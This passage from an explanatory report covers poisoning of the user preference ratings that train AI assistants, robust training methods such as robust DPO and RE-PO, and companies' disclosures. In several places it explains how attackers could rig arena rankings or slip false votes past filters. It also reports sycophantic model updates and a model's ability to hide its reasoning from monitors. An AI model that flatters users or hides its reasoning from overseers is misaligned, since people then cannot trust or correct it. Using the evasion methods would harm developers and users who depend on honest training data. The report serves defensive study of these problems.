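cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier

Without defences, the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier, because the attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per action. Requiring a login raises the price of an account, and limiting daily use raises the number of accounts the attacker needs. If the site also ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new prompt for each action, at an estimated $2.20 each. The 206,000 prompts in the example above would then cost about $450,000. A company promoting its own model could avoid much of this expense by recording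 its model's answers and looking for them on the site.

The researchers also tested whether voting patterns could identify attackers. An attacker who voted randomly on pairs without the target was easy to spot, but one who copied the public ranking on those pairs looked like an ordinary user. The site could catch the second kind by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for users whose votes match its errors. However, larger alterations make the ranking less useful to honest readers.

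In January 2025 Arena's team said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. An older version of its rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, names fake accounts as a concern and mentions plans for statistical checks and optional logins. The current rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking but don't describe any checks on voters. Keeping such checks secret makes them harder to evade but prevents outsiders from judging how well they work. Since June 2026 the site has also run a ranking for AI agents that uses signals such as retries and downloaded files. An attacker can fake these signals too, but that takes more work than casting a vote.

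A site that can't find every false vote can still publish how many its ranking would withstand. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) provides a way to calculate this number as votes arrive. Suppose model A has beaten model B in 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons. An attacker would need to add 2,000 forged votes for B to make them level, and with enough data the guaranteed number comes close to this count. In 1.8 million real Arena votes, the ranking of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When the method had to cover all pairs at once, it couldn't certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

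These attacks concern rankings, and an assistant's developer has a different problem. Someone rating answers in ChatGPT doesn't have to work out which model wrote them, but can't check a public ranking to see whether the ratings had an effect.

### When careful people disagree

Agreement is a poor measure of reliability when a question has no right answer. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, and they judged reasoning, organisation, writing style and other qualities separately. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The highest value for any quality and pair of models was 0.27, and several were below zero.

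On open questions, no vote looks strange, so comparing votes with the majority can't separate careless raters from thoughtful ones. A strategic rater can also hide among them by asking mostly open questions.

Filtering by agreement can also remove a minority's views from the data. Suppose 75% of users prefer long answers for a certain kind of question and 25% prefer short ones. The filter that Min and colleagues tested would discard every vote for the short answer, because past results give the long one more than a 70% chance of winning. The company would then see unanimous support for long answers. If the minority shares a language, religion or disability, the trained model could serve that group worse, even though its members rated honestly.

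Defences against poisoning can cause problems even when nobody is attacking. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (Wang and Zuccon, 2023) reports this for search engines that learn from users' clicks. SafetyMix's filters did slight harm when users were honest, even though its questions had agreed answers. The harm would probably be greater on matters of taste.

A company can reduce this risk by measuring reliability only on questions with known answers, such as arithmetic problems or whether a program runs. Someone who repeatedly prefers answers with wrong sums is probably not reading them, whatever their taste in prose. Zhao and colleagues also suggest comparing how users rank whole models rather than how they vote on single answers, because people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. Both methods can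 find careless users who vote often, but neither would catch someone who rates arithmetic honestly and lies only about one kind of product, such as egg cookers.

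## Training methods that tolerate bad ratings

Filters that delete suspicious ratings also delete honest ones. Several training methods instead keep all or most ratings and limit how much the bad ones can change the model.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

The robust DPO of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assumes that every label has the same known flip rate, e. It replaces DPO's loss for each pair with:

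corrected loss = ((1 − e) · loss on the label as given − e · loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a rater prefers answer A, and the model in training gives A an 80% chance of being preferred. DPO's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label, so it is 0.22 for the label "A is better" and 1.61 for "B is better". If 10% of labels are flipped (e = 0.1), the corrected losses are 0.05 and 1.78. The company gets "A is better" 90% of the time and "B is better" 10% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss on a clean label.

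This works for any pair. If a is the loss on the true label and b the loss on its reverse, the average corrected loss is:

((1 − e) · ((1 − e) · a − e · b) + e · ((1 − e) · b − e · a)) / (1 − 2e) = a

The terms in b cancel, and what remains of a has the factor (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e.

The correction is right only on average, and the corrected losses for single labels become more extreme as e approaches 0.5. With e = 0.4, the two labels in the example have corrected losses of −2.55 and 4.38, although their average, weighted by how often each label occurs, is still 0.22. At e = 0.5, the votes contain no information and the formula divides by zero. Leaving out the division doesn't help, because the average is then (1 − 2e) · a, which shrinks to zero.

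Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 large, a small older model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs of reviews. They randomly reversed each label with a probability of 0.4. A separate model scored how positive the new reviews were. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88, while robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. This was a favourable test, since the researchers set the reversal rate and removed pairs in which the two reviews were about equally positive.

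### When the guess is wrong

A company with real ratings has to guess e. If it assumes a flip rate of g, and answer A gets a share q of the votes, the corrected loss is lowest when the model's preference for A is:

(q − g) / (1 − 2g)

Suppose again that 80% of users prefer A and the true flip rate is 0.1, so A gets 74% of the votes.

| Assumed flip rate | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
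| Learned preference for A | 74% | 77% | 80% | 90% | No limit |

If the assumed flip rate is too low, part of the error remains uncorrected, while too high a rate exaggerates the majority's view. At an assumed rate of 0.3, the formula gives an impossible 110%, and the loss keeps falling however strongly the model favours A. This happens whenever the assumed rate is higher than the minority's share of the votes, here 26%.

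Most pairs in an assistant's data have only one vote, so there is no minority vote. A model flexible enough to fit each vote separately would therefore have this problem even with the right guess. The proof in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' paper avoids the problem by assuming limits on the model's parameters. In practice, a developer can stop training early.

Using one flip rate for every subject can also strengthen a false majority. In the earlier example about an obscure medicine, false votes gave the worse answer 68% of the total. Robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 0.1 would raise the model's preference for that answer to 72.5%, because the correction widens every majority.

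Later experiments have been less favourable to robust DPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that robust DPO reduced the decline in performance but did not prevent a noticeable drop. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulated reversals that depended on the answers' features, like those that occur when raters habitually choose the longer answer. At a reversal rate of 40%, none of the methods it compared recovered the true preferences.

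Robust DPO's correction can do harm when no errors have been added to the data. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3-8B with and without the correction and had an automatic judge compare its answers with a reference model's. After adjusting for length, the tuned model won 40.8% of the time with ordinary DPO and 37.3% with robust DPO.

### Learning how far to trust each rater

RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, estimates a reliability for each rater while it trains the model. It alternates between the two tasks much as Dawid and Skene's method does, but compares each label with the model's own prediction, so no two people have to rate the same answer:

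1. Start with a reliability of 0.9 for every rater.
2. For each label, calculate the confidence that it is correct, c = p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − r)), where r is the rater's reliability and p is the probability that the model gives to the label.
3. Train the model on the label with weight c and on the reversed label with weight 1 − c.
4. Move each rater's reliability towards the average confidence in their labels, and repeat from step 2.

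Suppose the model gives a label only a 20% chance of being right. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the confidence in the label is 0.69, and the model still learns mostly from the label as given. If the reliability is 0.6, the confidence is 0.27, so the model learns more from the reversed label than from the original.

The table shows the length-adjusted win rates. The MultiPref dataset has votes from 227 identified raters. The other dataset doesn't identify raters, so the researchers estimated a single reliability for all its labels.

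| Dataset and model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| No rater identities, Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| No rater identities, Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The method improved all four results, but the largest gain came from data in which it couldn't distinguish between raters. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discounting labels to which the model assigns low probability, regardless of who gave them. The gain also depends on settings such as the starting reliability. For Mistral-7B on the first dataset, the win rate was 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9, but about 31% with 0.75 or 0.99.

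Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the raters' true reliability if the model's predictions already match people's true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. If the model had learned to flatter users, for instance, the method might lower its reliability estimates for people who mark flattery down.

### Reversing a liar's votes

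Hosseini and colleagues learn a trust value for each rater, and this value can be negative. Suppose response A's true reward is 1.39 higher than response B's. A rater with a trust value of 1 chooses A 80% of the time, one with a value of 0 chooses A half the time, and one with a value of −1 chooses A 20% of the time. A vote for B from the third rater is therefore as strong evidence for A as a vote for A from the first. During training, a rater's trust value rises if their votes agree with the current reward model and falls if their votes contradict it.

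The tests used simulated robots and simulated raters. In one task with a robot arm, three raters were reliable and the fourth always favoured the worse behaviour. With the new method, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when trained on the true reward. The success rate stayed near zero with a method that weighted all four raters equally, and reached about half the new method's rate with one that filters suspicious comparisons.

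A rater who consistently lies can be more useful than one who clicks at random. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable raters, two random ones and one liar produced a score of 533. When a third random rater replaced the liar, the score was 263. The liar had this advantage in three of four such tests, but it had mostly disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

The method still needs a way to identify which raters are lying. As in the medicine example, reversing every reward and every trust value explains the votes equally well. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that scores all behaviour the same, so the first training step follows the majority. They compared this with starting the reward model with large random scores, and counted how often each learned the right direction in 200 simulations.

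| Raters | Start with equal scores | Start with large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters and equal starting scores, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, and roughly half the time when the numbers were equal. When adversarial raters were in the majority, the method assigned negative trust to the reliable raters and reversed their votes.

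This could also hurt an honest minority. Suppose 60 users prefer long answers and 40 prefer short ones. The method could give the 40 negative trust and count their votes for short answers as evidence that people want long ones, which is worse than ignoring them. A company could reduce both risks by including votes from raters it knows to be careful and fixing their trust at a positive value. Hosseini and colleagues leave the use of such known raters to future work.

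### Removing the votes that could do most harm

An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse will prefer the most influential ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, score each pair by how much reversing its label would shift DPO's training gradient. Reversing a label doesn't change the pair's score, so an attacker can't disguise the pair that way. If the company expects at most K reversed labels, the method removes the K pairs with the highest scores. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them lower weights.

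Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and K is 200. The 200 highest scores average 0.8, and the next highest is 0.5. Without the defence, an attacker could shift the average gradient by up to 200 × 0.8 / 10,000 = 0.016. Removing the 200 highest-scoring pairs lowers this limit to 200 × 0.5 / 9,800, or about 0.010.

But removing 200 honest pairs also shifts the gradient. Yang and colleagues prove a general upper limit on this shift, which in the example is (200 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.8) / 10,000 = 0.026. This is larger than any shift the attacker could have caused. The defence is therefore worthwhile only if the removed pairs affect the model in much the same way as the others. In the researchers' experiments, it helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-scoring pairs. Their proofs assume a much simpler model than a real assistant.

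### Guarantees for a limited number of flips

Some theoretical work puts an upper bound on the total harm that reversed labels can do while a system learns. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers a system that acts in each of K rounds and receives one label per round comparing its result with a fixed reference. An attacker can reverse at most C of the K labels. Regret is how much less the system's policy is worth than the best possible policy, added up over all rounds. If the best policy is worth 0.9 per round and the system averages 0.8 over 1,000 rounds, its regret is 100.

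Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, they prove that regret is at most about:

(d/κ) · (√(K/α) + C/α)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how strongly votes respond to small differences in reward. The company chooses α, the share of worst outcomes it cares about. An α of 1 gives the ordinary average.

With 10,000 rounds and α = 1, the bracket is 100 + C, where C is the number of reversed labels. A hundred reversed labels double the limit, and a thousand make it 11 times as large. If the company cares about the worst tenth of outcomes, the bracket becomes 316 + 10C, so each reversed label adds ten times as much. Because the penalty grows in proportion to C, the effect per round of a fixed number of false votes shrinks as honest votes accumulate, but it doesn't shrink if false votes remain a fixed share of the total.

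Ni and Lai achieve this with an influence cap on every vote. Before the vote arrives, the algorithm calculates a number u that is high when earlier comparisons reveal little about the features in question. It gives the vote this weight:

weight = min(1, χ/u)

If the threshold χ is 0.1, a familiar comparison with u = 0.05 gets full weight, and an unfamiliar one with u = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2. The weight multiplied by u never exceeds χ, so C false votes can add at most χ · C to the algorithm's margin of error.

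The company must know an upper limit on C in advance, the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the system must find the exact best plan in every round. The simulations were tiny, with nine possible choices and four outcomes. With 20 reversed labels in 6,000 rounds, regret was about 2,600 to 2,700, versus about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version without the cap. A third version, which ignored possible attacks, sometimes had lower regret than the protected one. But with 80 reversed labels, its margin of error failed to include the true reward in every trial.

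Adding raters doesn't remove the penalty. In Shi and colleagues' theory of imperfect feedback sources, more sources average out random noise but not errors the sources share. With 10,000 rounds and 100 sources, adding more helps little once each source's total error exceeds about 10.

### An attacker whose votes look ordinary

Suppose one person casts 200 false votes about an imaginary animal, spread over ten accounts that also rate other answers honestly. No published study appears to have tested any of these training methods against the rating-only attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, so predictions of how well they would resist this person rest mostly on argument.

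If 200 of a million votes were false, robust DPO would have almost no effect, because correcting for a flip rate of 0.0002 barely changes the loss.

Trust values would help if the attacker lied often enough. Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who gave adversarial answers a quarter or half of the time, and the rater's trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive. But that rater lied at random on every subject. If each of the ten accounts casts 20 false votes and 380 honest ones that match the consensus 80% of the time, it still matches the consensus on 76% of its votes overall. When votes are weighted by log(r / (1 − r)), where r is this match rate, as in Dawid and Skene's method, the account keeps about 83% of an honest user's weight. The attacker has to cast 3,800 honest votes, so trust values at least make the attack more work. Even the small loss of weight assumes that the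 model counts the false votes as wrong, and it has little basis for judging claims about an animal nobody else has rated.

Another approach reduces the influence of votes that contradict the model. Ordinary DPO gives these votes the most weight. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a loss under which a reversed label's influence falls to zero as its conflict with the model becomes extreme. But the attacker writes prompts for which the model is about equally likely to give the true and false answers, so the votes don't strongly contradict the model.

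The regret guarantee doesn't rule out the attack either. It limits the total loss over all rounds, and a false belief about one rare subject adds very little to that total.

### Plain limits on influence

A company could also limit how many ratings it uses from each account, or give all user ratings a small weight. The case for per-account limits is based on arithmetic, because no one appears to have published a test of them on an assistant's ratings.

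In the medicine example, 40 honest users voted 32 to 8 for the better answer before a group added 60 false votes. If three accounts cast those 60 votes, a cap of one vote per account on each subject reduces them to three, and the better answer wins with 74% of the vote. If 60 accounts cast one vote each, the cap changes nothing. Like the median rules, it limits the influence of a single account but not of many fake accounts acting together. It also requires software that can recognise when two prompts concern the same subject.

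A cap alone wouldn't protect a subject that honest users never rate, because no honest votes would offset even ten false ones. The company could ignore votes on a subject until, say, 50 accounts have rated answers about it. The attacker with ten accounts would then achieve nothing, but the company would also lose honest votes on rare subjects and in little-used languages.

Giving user ratings a small weight protects against bad ratings only where another reward signal opposes them. Suppose user votes favour a false answer by 2 and have a weight of 0.1, while the main reward has a weight of 0.9. If the main reward favours the true answer by 1, the total favours the true answer by 0.7. If the main reward scores both answers equally, the total favours the false answer by 0.2. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, this raises the false answer's probability from 5% to 28%.

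Meta's experiment with hearts partly tested small weights, although it involved no attacker. Even a weight of 0.1 nearly tripled the share of messages containing "bye".

Tests before release can catch what the other limits miss, but only if they cover the affected subject. The general benchmark in *LLM Hypnosis* did not cover the imaginary animal. If one test question in 100,000 concerns that animal, a test of 10,000 random questions has only about a 10% chance of including one.

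The company would do better to choose test topics from the rated conversations. A random sample of 10,000 from a million votes has an 86% chance of including at least one of the attacker's 200 votes. Staff could then ask the old and new models ordinary questions about each sampled topic and check any answers that had changed. They would still have to recognise false answers, which is easier when the answer describes an invented animal than when it gives a plausible report about share prices.

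## What assistant providers disclose about their defences

A company can filter its users' ratings without telling anyone, so outsiders know little about which defences are in use. In the most detailed public account, from 2023, Meta described how it had trained BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, on its users' votes.

### How Meta filtered BlenderBot's ratings

Xu and colleagues started with 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They dropped all votes from users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions, a method that Ju and colleagues had tested on simulated trolls. They then trained a 400-million-parameter reward model on several datasets.

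The table shows how accurately each version distinguished good messages from bad ones and safe messages from unsafe ones. The first test used only messages on which three crowdworkers had agreed, and the second used an existing public dataset.

| Training data | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' votes after filtering | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
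| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered votes | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Filtering raised accuracy on good and bad messages by 1.3 percentage points, about a sixth of the gap between users' votes and crowdworkers' labels. This gain is uncertain because it amounts to at most 24 messages. The researchers tested on 8% of their 22,928 crowdworker labels, or about 1,830 messages. Adding the filtered votes to the crowdworkers' labels raised accuracy by 0.4 points, which is at most seven messages and could easily be chance, but lowered accuracy on safety by 2.8 points.

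The filter may have achieved little because it had few votes to use. About 19% of BlenderBot 3's conversations contained any votes, and those averaged only two or three. The filter also compared users with a model trained on other users' votes, so it could remove people who voted unusually but couldn't correct a mistake that most users shared. The paper doesn't report how many users the filter removed, or how many of them were careless, hostile or simply in a minority.

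In another comparison, a reward model trained on 1,931 crowdworker labels was more accurate (82.5%) than one trained on about 80,000 unfiltered user votes (80.7%). Three crowdworkers typically judged each message, so the labels took about 5,800 judgments, which would have cost $580 at an assumed 10 cents each. Adding the users' votes to these labels raised accuracy to 83.8%. With 7,724 crowdworker labels, the votes no longer helped, and accuracy was 87.0% with them and 87.1% without.

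A company in Meta's position would therefore gain more from spending a modest amount on crowdworkers' labels than from this filter, and users' votes would help mainly while it had few such labels. As noted earlier, though, the test favours crowdworkers. Meta also needed its users, because the crowdworkers labelled messages from users' conversations.

Training the chatbot directly on users' votes barely helped. When Xu and colleagues tried this on a version with 3 billion parameters, the share of good answers, as judged by their main reward model, rose from 83.3% to 85.1%. When they instead trained a reward model on users' votes and used it to label the chatbot's past messages, the share rose to 89.5%. A reward model can reduce the effect of some bad votes and label the many messages that nobody rated.

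Meta took further precautions with the full version of BlenderBot 3x, which had 175 billion parameters. In later rounds of training, it used a message as a good or bad example only if the reward model's confidence was above 80%. It also left out good examples from users who had written unsafe messages. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new chatbot's answers good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Meta changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the filtering contributed.

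### Checks on paid raters

The crowdworkers' labels may have been more useful partly because Meta screened the workers with an onboarding task and combined three people's verdicts on each message.

AI companies that buy preference data on a larger scale can check it more thoroughly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000. The buyer and the data company first agree on detailed instructions that cover difficult cases. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer uses the first batches to refine the task and expects to discard more data from them than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

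Paying for data doesn't guarantee its quality. Lambert writes that some data companies have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. AI companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model.

People who press thumbs-down in a chat app go through none of these steps, and nobody corrects them if they misunderstand the task. A company that pays raters can also have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, which Lambert mentions as a possible way to avoid sycophancy.

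A company could ask trained reviewers to check some of its users' ratings. In its description of how it handles consumer data, OpenAI reserves the right to send selected content to service providers for "data annotation". These annotators could re-judge a sample of rated answers, as Meta's crowdworkers did, but the permission is too general to show whether they do.

### What current documents disclose

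The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Developers have to follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, which requires them to state whether they trained on user data, but not whether they checked the reliability of users' ratings.

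#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes filtering public datasets for quality and safety. For data from users of ChatGPT and the company's coding assistant, Codex, it mentions only filtering to reduce personal information. OpenAI's help article on training also mentions only this step.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning. It also states that Anthropic may train on chats if users give thumbs feedback. The company may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased models. It can train and question those employees more easily than it can the public.

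The EU form ends with an optional box for other information about data processing. OpenAI and Anthropic could have described checks on raters there, but both entered "not applicable" or its abbreviation. Their answers are weak evidence about whether they run such checks, because the form has no question about them.

Anthropic discloses some limits on which ratings can reach training, but none based on the quality of the ratings. As noted earlier, it excludes Claude Code's session survey. According to Anthropic's help article for commercial customers, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can also switch off the thumbs buttons for all its members. An employer worried about careless votes, or about employees sharing confidential chats, can use this setting to prevent votes altogether.

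An omission from one document is weak evidence that a company has no rule on the subject, because companies spread their rules over many pages. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six AI developers and found that one of them, OpenAI, relied on at least six separate policies.

#### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data and users' interactions with the model among its training data. Interactions could include thumbs votes, but the term is too broad to show whether Google trained on them. The trained teams that review Gemini feedback might notice a nonsensical complaint, but they would have more trouble judging a thumbs-down with no comment from someone whose other votes they can't see.

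In its general account of AI training data, Meta writes that data labels may include "human ratings", which could come from paid raters, users or both. In its experiment with heart reactions, Meta tried filtering to correct a bias in honest reactions, so that filtering doesn't show how Meta treats careless or hostile users today.

Microsoft has published training-data summaries for many models, including its Phi series. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades such summaries from A+ to F. It gave Phi-4's summary a D for transparency and the only F for usefulness. These grades concern training data in general and don't show how Microsoft handles user ratings of its assistant, Copilot.

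The other large companies also received low grades. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's got a C+ and a C. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises vague wording, such as a statement that a company "may" use a certain filter. Similarly, if a company writes that it may train on thumbs feedback, readers can't tell whether it used any for a particular model.

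#### Cursor

Cursor has described its training cycle, including its fixes for reward hacking, in more detail than most companies. In the company's post, Jackson and colleagues write that learning from users is noisy and requires large batches of data. Large batches also limit any one person's influence, although the post gives a different reason for using them and doesn't discuss unreliable users.

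Two of Cursor's plans could give each user more influence. The company is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. It also expects its AI agents to work for longer on their own, so users would give feedback less often but on a whole result each time. An employee who gives careless feedback on every task would supply about 0.001% of the feedback among 100,000 users, but 2% in a version trained for an organisation of 50 people.

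### What OpenAI changed after the GPT-4o rollback

In May 2025, after withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI announced changes to how it tests, approves and announces models. None of them involved checking who had rated an answer or how carefully. The company promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good
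- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its other tests, including those of whether models follow its published rules
- explain updates and their known limitations more openly

OpenAI did introduce sycophancy tests. Its later *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model, includes results from two of them, which the blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

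The second result is especially relevant because the A/B tests of the failed update had measured whether users liked the model but not whether it flattered them. The same blog post calls the improvement large but warns that, in the longer term, a model trained to avoid flattery that people recognise may learn to flatter them in ways they don't notice.

OpenAI has also tested for a related problem, emotional reliance on the model. With GPT-5.1, it reported early measurements from real conversations, and it continues such measurements after launch. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it added tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model. These can reveal problems that a single answer wouldn't show, such as a model that gradually encourages a user to depend on it.

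The evidence that OpenAI has kept its other promises is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before release. This resembles the promised alpha phase, although selected partners may not be typical users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI introduced those tests because of security risks, including Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so they don't show that it would delay a model for being too flattering. The card also discloses some of Astra's weaknesses, such as its greater ability to hide its reasoning from monitors.

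Sycophancy tests can detect flattery whether it comes from careless votes, a campaign to manipulate ratings or users' sincere preferences. But the results don't show whether OpenAI still uses the reward signal based on thumbs votes or, if it does, how much weight that signal has.

### Secrecy and disclosure

A company has good reason to keep some details of a filter secret. Suppose it drops every user who disagrees with its model on more than 30% of votes. An attacker who knows this limit can cast 30 false votes in every 100 and make sure the other 70 agree with the model, for instance by rating answers to easy questions honestly. If the attacker has to guess and casts 30 false votes when the limit is 20%, the company drops all 100. Attackers can't easily find the limit by trial and error, because they don't learn whether the company used their votes.

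Companies also keep quiet for commercial reasons. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The EU's disclosure rules also allow for trade secrets, according to Maynard, a blogger who compares the published summaries.

Disclosure is useful because a defence may work less well than its developer thinks. Meta's published results show that removing unreliable users made little difference. If Meta had announced only that it removed them, readers might have assumed that this solved most of the problem. Meta also released about 154,000 pieces of user feedback and crowdworkers' labels for about 23,000 messages, so other researchers can try their own methods on real votes.

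Disclosure would also help honest minorities whose votes a filter removes. Without it, neither they nor anyone who might object on their behalf can know that this has happened.

Releasing the ratings themselves would often violate people's privacy, because a vote means little unless the conversation is released with it. Someone who has agreed only to let a company train on a chat hasn't agreed to let strangers read it. BlenderBot 3's users, however, were adults who had agreed to terms that allowed publication. Meta removed identifying details, and users could tick a box to withhold a conversation.

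A company can publish how well a defence works without showing attackers how to get past it. OpenAI reports such results for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an assistant reads, such as a web page. In one set of tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, to test Astra.

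For ratings, a company could add known false votes to a copy of its data and report how many its filter caught. It should also report how many honest users the filter removed, since a filter that deletes everyone's votes would catch every false one. An outside tester could see the filter's exact limits in confidence and check that the added votes resembled a real attack.
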